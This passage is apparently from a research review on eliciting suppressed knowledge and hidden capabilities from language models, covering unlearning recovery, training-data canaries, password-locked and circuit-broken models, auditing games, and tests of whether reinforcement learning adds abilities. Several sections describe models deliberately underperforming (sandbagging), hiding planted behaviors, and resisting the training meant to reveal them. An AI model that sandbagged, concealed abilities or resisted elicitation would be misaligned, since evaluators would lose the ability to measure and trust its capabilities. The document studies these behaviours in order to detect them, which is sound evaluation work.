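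Deeb and Roger ran two checks on the test. The first was whether fine-tuning could teach a model the held-out facts. They invented people with random birth years, took a model that had never seen any of them, and trained it on four fifths of the set. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31 percent, not far above chance. The second check was whether the test could detect knowledge that was certainly present. They taught a model the birth years using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. The first half did not change, so the knowledge had to still be there. Hiding the birth years lowered accuracy on them to 35 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 83 percent.

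The results were different when the researchers taught a model the invented birth years by ordinary fine-tuning and then used the unlearning methods to remove them. The recovery rate remained high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, those lower rates are close to what guessing would produce. Knowledge from a brief round of fine-tuning may be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. Experiments that implant a fact or ability and then hide it may therefore be a poor guide to what a model learned in pretraining.

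Failing to recover a fact still doesn't prove it is gone. Fine-tuning on some facts helps recover others only if unlearning suppressed them all in a similar way. If it suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, Deeb and Roger would expect their test to miss the hidden facts.

### Which examples bring knowledge back

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples with similar sentence structure often restores deleted knowledge better than fine-tuning on examples about the same subject. Researchers had generally assumed that examples about the same subject work best. The team took a Llama model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors through fine-tuning, and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tried to recover those authors' full names with two kinds of examples. One kind asked for other details about the same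 ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other kind asked for full names in nearly the same wording, but for different authors.

With all three unlearning methods, training on the similarly worded questions restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. At one stage of unlearning, the similarly worded questions restored names after a few training steps, while questions about the same authors restored none even after many.

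Yoon and colleagues also reexamined an earlier benchmark in which training on related subjects had seemed to work better. Its sets of training examples differed in size, so the model had trained longer on some than on others. When they trained the model for the same number of steps on every set and compared the best results, most of that advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter knowledge, meaningless placeholder text worked about as well as text about the characters.

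Sentence structure may help explain the high recovery rates that Deeb and Roger found, since their training and test questions had the same multiple-choice format. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the synthetic stories in the book experiments came with the same form of instruction as the novels but barely restored recall. The main experiment by Yoon and colleagues also used facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning, and these may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining.

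Developers can use the finding to make unlearning more robust. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning them, later fine-tuning restored less of the unlearned knowledge. The finding can also help evaluators choose training examples. To look for suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology, they could fine-tune a model on harmless questions in the same format as the test. This may work better than fine-tuning on safe articles about the same organisms, and it carries less risk of teaching the model the answers.

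### From suppressed knowledge to untested skills

Fine-tuning is the extraction technique with the closest counterpart in capability testing, because evaluators already train models to bring out their best performance. If training on ten harmless examples can raise a score by 30 points, a low score after refusal training or unlearning is poor evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. Evaluators should fine-tune the model before they draw that conclusion, especially if its users will be able to do the same. Users can sometimes do this even when the weights are private, as Liu and colleagues did when they trained GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' fine-tuning services.

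These results are harder to extend to untested skills, because the studies concern knowledge the models had already displayed. Zephyr scored 64.4 percent before unlearning, so Łucki and colleagues could tell that a return to 61.6 percent was almost complete. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model can plan a cyberattack has no earlier score for comparison. If fine-tuning raises the success rate from 30 to 45 percent, the evaluator can't tell whether 45 percent is the model's limit. If fine-tuning changes nothing, the model may lack the skill, or the examples may have been unsuitable.

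The base model can serve as the missing comparison for knowledge from pretraining, as it did for the books in Llama, but not for skills gained in post-training. Researchers who study password-locked models avoid this problem by hiding a skill whose level they have already measured. If a developer filtered hazardous documents out of the pretraining data, fine-tuning may have no hazardous knowledge to bring back.

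Skills are also hard to divide into independent parts. A model that practices on some programming tasks will usually get better at others, so improvement on new tasks doesn't show that the ability was there before. Deeb and Roger give this as the reason their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding. They also filtered their hazardous-knowledge questions, because some of the original ones tested skills and others relied on the same piece of information.

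Recovery can also depend on the kind of test. After applying the unlearning method RMU to a model, Hu and colleagues could easily restore its performance on multiple-choice questions but couldn't effectively get it to complete sentences from the deleted material. Evaluators who see a model's multiple-choice score recover after fine-tuning should therefore also give it open-ended tasks.

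## Models with deliberately hidden capabilities

Researchers can measure how much a method misses by hiding something themselves and then looking for it. In extraction research, they plant random strings in the training data. In capability research, they train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then try to restore its performance without the password.

### Random strings in the training data

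Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call a string planted in training data a canary. In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Nothing else in the data could help the model predict those nine digits. The researchers then ranked all billion possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave each one in that sentence. The planted number ranked first, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

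They measure memorization by a canary's *exposure*, which depends on its rank:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With a billion candidates, a canary in first place has an exposure of log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. In 1,000th place it would have about 20 bits, and in last place none. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when guessing in order of probability. A number that was never in the training data has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 10 bits, so luck is a poor explanation for high exposure. Researchers can score a sample of the candidates, rather than all billion, and fit a curve to the results.

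A model can rank a canary highly without producing it. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, but the canary began with 2, so greedy decoding would have missed a number that the model ranked first out of a billion.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. They inserted canaries made of random words into its training data between one and 10,000 times. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10 bits, which means the canary ranked in about the top thousandth of the candidates. Their extraction methods did not come close to recovering the words, but the ranking shows that the model had retained some information about them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) likewise compares the probability of a planted code with those of other codes to detect slight memorization that doesn't appear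 in the model's output.

Planting many canaries lets a researcher measure an extraction gap. If a researcher plants 100 canaries, finds that 60 have high exposure and recovers 15 of those 60 by sampling, the sampling method has missed 45 memorized canaries.

### Locking a skill behind a password

A skill has no single correct string to rank, so Greenblatt and colleagues used the model's performance with a password as the reference. To build a password-locked model, they collected answers to the same kind of problem from a strong model and a weak one. They then fine-tuned the strong model's base version to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and the weak model's answers when it didn't.

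The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it shows what an ordinary test would find. Researchers can then calculate how much of this gap a method closes without the password:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10 percent when locked, 60 percent with the password and 50 percent after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has closed 80 percent of the gap.

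Greenblatt and colleagues locked models' ability to write code, solve math problems, answer multiple-choice questions and explain bugs in code. They also used a simplified task in which a model had to apply several functions in a row. For every task but the last, the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

### What demonstrations and rewards recovered

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a full solution contains more information than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorize.

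For bug explanations, a few demonstrations raised the score a lot, but never to the level the model reached with the password. The locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Training it on the strong model's own explanations brought it very close to that level, but an evaluator wouldn't have those explanations.

The quality of the demonstrations limited the results more than their number did. The researchers also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own best, no matter how many of its answers they were trained on. This matters most when a model may be better than any available expert, because nobody can then write demonstrations as good as the model's hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested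 Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that the Llama 7B result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked others too. This often worked even when each subject had a different password, though the results varied by subject on multiple-choice questions. Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set weren't very effective.

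A tester who has no good demonstrations but can recognize a correct answer can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt problems and trained it on its successes. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and bug explanations, as long as the locked model already succeeded often enough. It worked less well on math, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at math. When they locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning failed because the model produced nothing good to reward.

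Reinforcement learning has the same weakness as repeated sampling. It can make a rare success common, but only if the success occurs first. In one version of the method, the model generated 640 answers per round. If it solved problems only once in 10,000 attempts, it would produce a correct answer about once every 16 rounds.

### Steering a model's internal activity

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on models also trained with circuit-breaking to make them harder to unlock. Circuit-breaking disrupts a model's internal activity when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting worked on multiple-choice questions in that study, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code.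 The 2026 paper also reports that activation steering, which alters a model's hidden states as it runs, failed in the earlier study, but it then overturns much of that conclusion.

Steering relies on a direction in the model's hidden states that separates good performance from bad. Researchers usually push the states a fixed distance along that direction. Le and colleagues instead use a method they call grafting, which sets the states' position along the direction to the value it has when the model performs well.

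The difference matters because the lock works like a switch. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the position was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the position about 61 percent of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, another common form of steering, usually did little for this model, and a push that stopped short of the threshold would fail in the same way.

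Le and colleagues tested grafting on multiple-choice questions with 11 password-locked models of up to 32 billion parameters. It recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the gap on average, about as much as fine-tuning. On three of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 94, 99 and 44 percent. On code writing, it recovered at least 92 percent of the gap in three models that specialize in code, but only 39 percent in a general model. It also damaged the general model's ability to write code even with the password.

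However, the comparison with fine-tuning gives grafting an advantage, because the researchers used the password to record the unlocked model's internal activity. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough, but an evaluator who can make even one pair already knows how to bring out good performance. Without the password, grafting closed only about 28 percent of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning needs correct answers, which evaluators are more likely to have than the password.

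Grafting could still help an evaluator who can get the model to perform well on a harmless subject. It closed about 90 percent of the gap in hazardous knowledge using recordings made while the unlocked model answered grade-school science questions. Grafting from a harmless subject would also be less likely than fine-tuning to teach the model the subject being tested.

Grafting largely failed on circuit-broken models. On those that Le and colleagues built, it recovered none of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent, although the models still performed well with the password. On the circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89 percent when the researchers looked only at the probabilities of the option letters. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35 percent once they required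 coherent answers. Hu and colleagues had found a similar difference between multiple-choice and open-ended tests after unlearning.

### Changing a few attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for the parts of a model involved in underperformance by studying attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. They recorded the heads' activity while a model answered questions honestly and while it followed an instruction to underperform, and measured how closely the heads' activity varied together. In all four models they tested, these connections became sparser within groups of related heads when the model underperformed.

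They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This restored more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. A stronger version trains only those heads, using correct demonstrations. When the researchers instructed a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters to underperform, it scored 24 percent on a general-knowledge test. Training the selected heads raised this to 71 percent, compared with 68 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

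They also tested this version on the two kinds of models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows accuracy in percent, and LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing prompting method | 57.8 | 51.4 | 60.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
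| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, putting five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as the new method, or better. The new method had a clear advantage only on the circuit-broken chat model.

The poor results for fine-tuning are more surprising, since it had worked well in the other studies. They may be due to the choice of demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from a general-knowledge test, while the released models hide hazardous knowledge, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from outside the locked subjects help little. The number of demonstrations may also matter, since the 2024 experiments needed a few hundred for multiple choice. Evaluators who report that fine-tuning didn't raise a score should say which demonstrations they used and how many.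 They can also try a few solved examples in the prompt, which takes little effort and may work better.

### One correct demonstration

The UK AI Security Institute tested elicitation under more realistic conditions, with one team hiding the capabilities and another looking for them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game in which the first team prepared five models and password-locked two of them, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One, called Cedar, underperformed on many tasks. The other, Oak, did so only on a set of hacking challenges. The second team didn't know which models were locked. The results below include experiments from after the game:

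| Method | Cedar (broad lock) | Oak (selective lock) |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the prompt | Little improvement | Some improvement, but no clear difference from honest models |
| Training on one demonstration of the tested task | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| Training on one demonstration of a different task | Large gains from most tasks | Almost no gain |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain |
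| Adding random noise to the weights | Small, inconsistent gains | Small, inconsistent gains |

Prompting misled the testers because different honest models improved with different prompts, including some that had nothing to do with the task, such as Bible verses. Training against refusals lowered most scores in this game, although it had brought out hidden capabilities in earlier studies. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training examples much closer to the test.

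Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task always worked, but the scores are hard to interpret. This training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training did more than remove the lock. Some honest models also improved. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 percent, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

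For an evaluator, the most important result is the difference between Cedar and Oak. If nobody can demonstrate or grade the dangerous task, the evaluator has to train the model on other tasks and hope that the improvement carries over. It did for Cedar, which had the broad lock, but not for Oak, which had the selective one. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen better transfer, but the subjects they trained on were also locked, while Oak's lock covered none of the other tasks.

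### Whether planted locks are too shallow

Researchers usually install these locks with a short round of fine-tuning, so the locks may be easier to undo than natural failures. The hidden skill may also be unusually easy to elicit, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their strong models on the task they then hid. Deeb and Roger found that facts from fine-tuning were easier to erase than facts from pretraining, which is another reason not to treat planted and natural cases alike.

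Greenblatt and colleagues tested the objection on models with only 18 million parameters, using a task that required applying functions in a row. They trained some models normally and locked them afterward, and trained others in the locked state from the start. The second group took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small. The objection is partly right, but the experiment is too simple to show how much harder it would be to unlock a large model.

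How a capability was hidden may matter more than how deeply, and a method that works in one case may fail in another, even within the same model family. Le and colleagues compared models that underperformed because of an instruction, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Grafting needed a different direction in each case, and recordings from models with instructions recovered almost nothing in fine-tuned ones. For models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, recovery on multiple-choice questions was 95 to 101 percent of the gap, but grafting failed in three of four usable runs with a version that wrote out its answers freely.

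Studies of planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, also show that the training method affects how easily the behaviors are found. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent had more success with models that had learned the behavior from synthetic documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations. The behaviors were harder to find in models that had also been trained not to disclose them.

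Some planted behaviors are artificially easy to find by looking inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences in internal activity on just the first few tokens of unrelated web text revealed the subject. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behavior.

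Careless training can also make a planted behavior harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a technique that translates hidden states into words to examine 19 models with harmless planted quirks. The technique tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. A method may therefore fail because fine-tuning damaged the model, not because the behavior is well hidden. Researchers who build locked models should check that they still perform normally on unrelated tasks.

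Planted locks are more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. If a method can't undo a simple lock on a model that otherwise works normally, evaluators shouldn't rely on it to show that a model lacks a skill. If it succeeds, they know only that it works on locks of that kind. An evaluator could lock a copy of the model under test, run the whole elicitation procedure on it and publish the share of the locked skill recovered next to the model's score. Several different locks, including a selective one, would make a better test than a single lock that is easy to install.

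### Censored models as a natural test

Some commercial models suppress knowledge because their developers trained them to. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often refuse to answer or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They selected 90 test questions from 960 that another AI model had generated, and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 relevant facts. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

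Ordinary questioning recovered 26 percent of the facts from one model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects raised this to 73 percent. The training examples contained none of the censored facts, so the model must already have stored them. Other techniques also helped, and the two that the researchers tried on much larger models worked there too. No technique eliminated false answers, and one that had succeeded on planted models did worse than ordinary questioning on both of the main models.

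These results answer part of the objection, since fine-tuning on unrelated examples worked on a lock that the researchers hadn't installed. But the researchers had favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the censorship was already incomplete. The test also lacks the main advantage of a planted lock, which is a password that shows how many of the 1,500 facts the model knows. The missing 27 percent could therefore be facts that the model still suppresses or facts that it never learned. Finally, the test covers only facts, and developers who suppress a skill might leave a different kind of lock.

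Deliberate underperformance has no counterpart in stored text, and it may extend to resisting the training meant to bring out a model's abilities. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that reasoning models that researchers had trained to underperform strategically resisted reinforcement learning, a method that had largely succeeded on the password-locked models of 2024.

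## Telling a revealed capability from one the test supplied

When a model gives the right answer, the tester has to find out where it came from. The prompt may have contained it, or the training meant to bring out an ability may have taught it. In an extreme example from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues pasted Wikipedia passages into the prompt and told a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat them word for word. The model repeated 70.1 percent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages from articles that appeared after its training ended. It can't have memorized the later passages, so its success with the first group isn't evidence of memorization either.

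A more serious test can fail in the same way. An earlier group had proposed searching automatically for a prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counting the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The second prompt contained several words from the remark, which the search allows. Llama may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but passing this test doesn't show that it did.

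### The test against matched controls

Cooper and colleagues propose comparing each passage with matched controls, which are passages from the same kind of source, with the same length and format, that the model can't have seen. They fix the model, the prompts and the decoding rule before looking at any scores. They then score every passage, usually by its generation probability, which teacher forcing gives exactly. They choose a maximum rate for wrongly calling an unseen passage memorized, and use the controls' scores to set a threshold that keeps the error rate at or below it.

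Suppose researchers have 19 controls and accept a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If the model had never seen the tested passage, the passage's score would come from the same pool as the control scores and be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first 5 percent of the time. The threshold is therefore the highest control score. If the best control has a probability of 0.002 percent and the tested passage has 0.3 percent, the researchers can claim that the model memorized the passage. With 99 controls, the threshold for the same error rate would be the fifth-highest control score.

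In general, they calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (number of controls + 1)

and claim memorization if p is no higher than the error rate they chose. With 19 controls, p can't fall below 5 percent, so a researcher who wants a 1 percent error rate needs at least 99 controls. Statisticians call this a conformal test. It makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, only that an unseen passage would score like the controls.

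If a prompt contains the answer and the model merely copies it, the controls score as high as the training passages. The threshold then rises and the researchers make no claim, so the test needs no separate rule against such prompts.

The error rate applies to each passage separately, so a researcher who tests 1,000 unseen passages at 5 percent should expect about 50 false claims of memorization. A passage that scores below the threshold remains undecided, since a different prompt might have raised its score. The result also depends on how well the controls match the tested passages. If the controls are harder to predict than the tested passages would be without memorization, the threshold is too low and false claims become more common. If some controls reuse text from the training data, the threshold may be too high, causing the test to miss memorized passages.

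### Short passages and whole books

To see how often ordinary tests mistake predictable text for memorized text, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and used greedy decoding to continue them. They tested 5,000 passages from the training data and 5,000 from later articles:

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages continued exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
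| False-positive rate from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| False positives as a share of apparent extraction | 24% | about 5% |

So about a quarter of the apparent extraction of 10-token passages would also appear with text the model had never seen. The figure for 50 tokens is probably too high, because it comes from a single control passage that overlapped with the training data.

Longer passages give a lower raw rate but better evidence of memorization. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the model had to assign a 10-token passage a probability of about 95 percent for it to count as memorized. A 50-token passage needed only about 0.0009 percent. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the memorized share was 1.06 percent for the short passages and 2.64 percent for the long ones.

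A single book calls for a different comparison, because it isn't a random sample from anything. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was a novel he published in 2025. They computed the probability of every overlapping 50-token passage in both books and used the highest value in the newer one as the threshold, after removing quotations from older works. (The control for *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven.")

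The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1 percent that the earlier study of books used. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens still works out to an average of about 38 percent per token, and no passage that was new to the model was that predictable from beginning to end.

By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 percent of the book was in passages that the model would reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts, with 95 percent confidence. Allowing up to five token edits raises this to 18.7 percent. A passage that barely meets the measure's threshold for memorization would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

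The book comparison has no guaranteed error rate, because the threshold comes from a single control book whose passages overlap. Still, the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. Raising it 100,000-fold lowers the memorized share of *The Da Vinci Code* only to 55.6 percent. The method also doesn't find much memorization in every book from the training data. In Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold.

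Cooper and colleagues propose a definition of extractable memorization with two requirements. The passage must score higher than matched text that the model never saw, which shows that the model memorized it. A stated method must also reproduce the passage with near certainty within a stated number of queries. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* meets the first requirement but not the second.

### What would count as a control for a skill

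A similar definition could work for capabilities. A test would reveal a capability if the model did better than comparable models that lack it and were given the same help, and if someone with a realistic budget could get the same performance.

The budget requirement is the easier one to adopt. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, already define capabilities this way. They argue that it is more useful to ask what a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training than what is strictly possible, because a language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some probability. In their terms, training elicits a capability when it makes behaviors the model could already produce within those limits more frequent, and creates one when it brings new behaviors within those limits.

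A control is harder to find for capabilities than for memorized text. In extraction, the control is a passage the model didn't see in training, and reciting it counts as a false positive. But a model that solves a problem it hasn't seen has shown the skill the tester was looking for, so evaluators can't rely on new tasks alone. They usually need a control model that lacks the skill.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built models that could serve this purpose, although their aim was to make open models safer. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some without documents about biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. The models had the same design and amount of training, and the filtering didn't noticeably lower scores on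 unrelated subjects.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. This is close to asking a model to repeat a passage in the prompt. The high scores show that the models can use information they are given, but not that they had stored it.

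Filtered models also help interpret gains from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly restored hazardous knowledge in models treated with circuit-breaking, but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. When such unrelated training restores a score, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already.

Scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gave the right answer to 46 percent of the questions in the original biology test, where guessing would give 25 percent. When the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the biology documents, scores often rose. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit clues in the questions. Without a filtered model for comparison, an evaluator could have mistaken a gain like this for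 hidden knowledge coming back.

Suppose that fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score from 40 to 70 percent and its filtered twin's from 30 to 45. Then 15 of the ordinary model's 30 points would probably have come without the stored knowledge, and only the other 15 are evidence of that knowledge. Cooper and colleagues make the same subtraction with their false-positive rate. The subtraction comes with no guarantee, however, because the conformal test can't certify an error rate below one half with a single control.

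A filtered twin of a frontier model would also require a second pretraining run, which few developers would pay for. The filter may remove so much related science that the twin is a poor match for the original, or it may miss some of the dangerous documents. A developer can filter out a body of facts, but a skill such as planning draws on too much of the training data to be filtered out.

An easier control is to give a weaker model the same help, but the result is informative only if the weaker model succeeds. If a small model can complete a hacking task once it has the tester's outline, the outline probably supplied most of the capability. If the small model fails, the larger one may still have learned what it needed from the outline, because it is better at using help. A control model that is too weak therefore makes false claims of a revealed capability more likely, just as control text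 that is too hard to predict makes false claims of memorization more likely.

Tasks created after the model's training ended rule out a memorized solution, but the prompt or the fine-tuning could still have taught the skill. For facts, invented material can rule out both explanations, as Deeb and Roger's made-up birth years did. The synthetic stories were a similar control in the experiments with copyrighted books.

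Another option is to measure how much information the training supplied. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) records how surprising each correct answer is to the model just before the model trains on it. An answer the model gave a probability of one quarter counts as two bits, and an answer it was sure of counts as zero. The paper adds up these bits and subtracts the total for the finished model on the same number of new answers. The difference is how much the model learned that also applies to new questions.

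Suppose a model guesses at random on four-option questions, trains on ten of them and then answers 1,000 new ones perfectly. The ten answers supplied at most 20 bits. Specifying 1,000 unrelated answers takes 2,000 bits, so the model must already have stored nearly all of them. The argument is weaker for skills, because a single example can resolve a lot of uncertainty about a general rule, so ten might teach a simple procedure that solves a thousand problems.

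### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or creates them. Li and Liu explain how it could produce large gains without creating anything. Many versions reward correct answers but penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

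where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, training multiplies the weight of correct answers by about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts would then be right about 96 percent of the time. One that was right once in a billion attempts would still be right only about 0.002 percent of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether trained models had gained anything new by comparing them with their starting models on math, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of one set of math problems than its trained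 version did. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Answers in the AIME, a math competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63 percent of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct line of reasoning. On the AIME, five of the six they could judge did. The same pattern appeared on programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing.

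This design can show that a model already had an ability, because any genuine success before training is enough, but it can't show that reinforcement learning never creates one. Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained models' solutions already existed in the base models' output, but they based this on a probability comparison that covered only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the results at every number of attempts.

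The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks the original model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for robot-sorting puzzles based on an old video game. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Standard reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and later only for programs that passed every test. For about 450 training steps in this second phase, fewer than 1 percent of its programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

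The new language makes memorized solutions implausible, although the model may have combined skills it already had. Zero successes in 128 attempts at one puzzle rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a success rate above about 2.3 percent. The same result across 100 test puzzles rules out an average above roughly 0.02 percent. The model could still have produced correct solutions more rarely than that before training. By Li and Liu's definition, training would still count as creating a capability if nobody could have found those solutions on a realistic budget. The partial rewards also gave the model information about how close each program was to a solution, which more attempts alone would not provide. On a harder family of puzzles, even this method never produced a complete solution.

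Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model with 7 billion parameters that could use a search tool. They trained it on 200 search questions and counted how many problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts:

| Type of problem (100 each) | Before training | After training | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math without search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
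| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last type, the original model was slightly better with a single attempt, but the trained model took a growing lead as the number of attempts increased. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on tasks that need a chain of searches. However, the table shows the same gains and losses for independent searches. If training made no real difference, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would still occur about 22 percent of the time. A question with a 1 percent success rate would also go unsolved in 64 attempts more than half the time, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved questions. Zhai and colleagues think training made the model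 use its better existing strategies more often, which Li and Liu would call elicitation.

Outside help can also overcome the lack of successes to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) selected problems near the limit of what each model could do and trained it on 20 solutions from a teacher before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This combination raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the teacher's solutions added outside information, so the experiment can't show what the models would have discovered by themselves.

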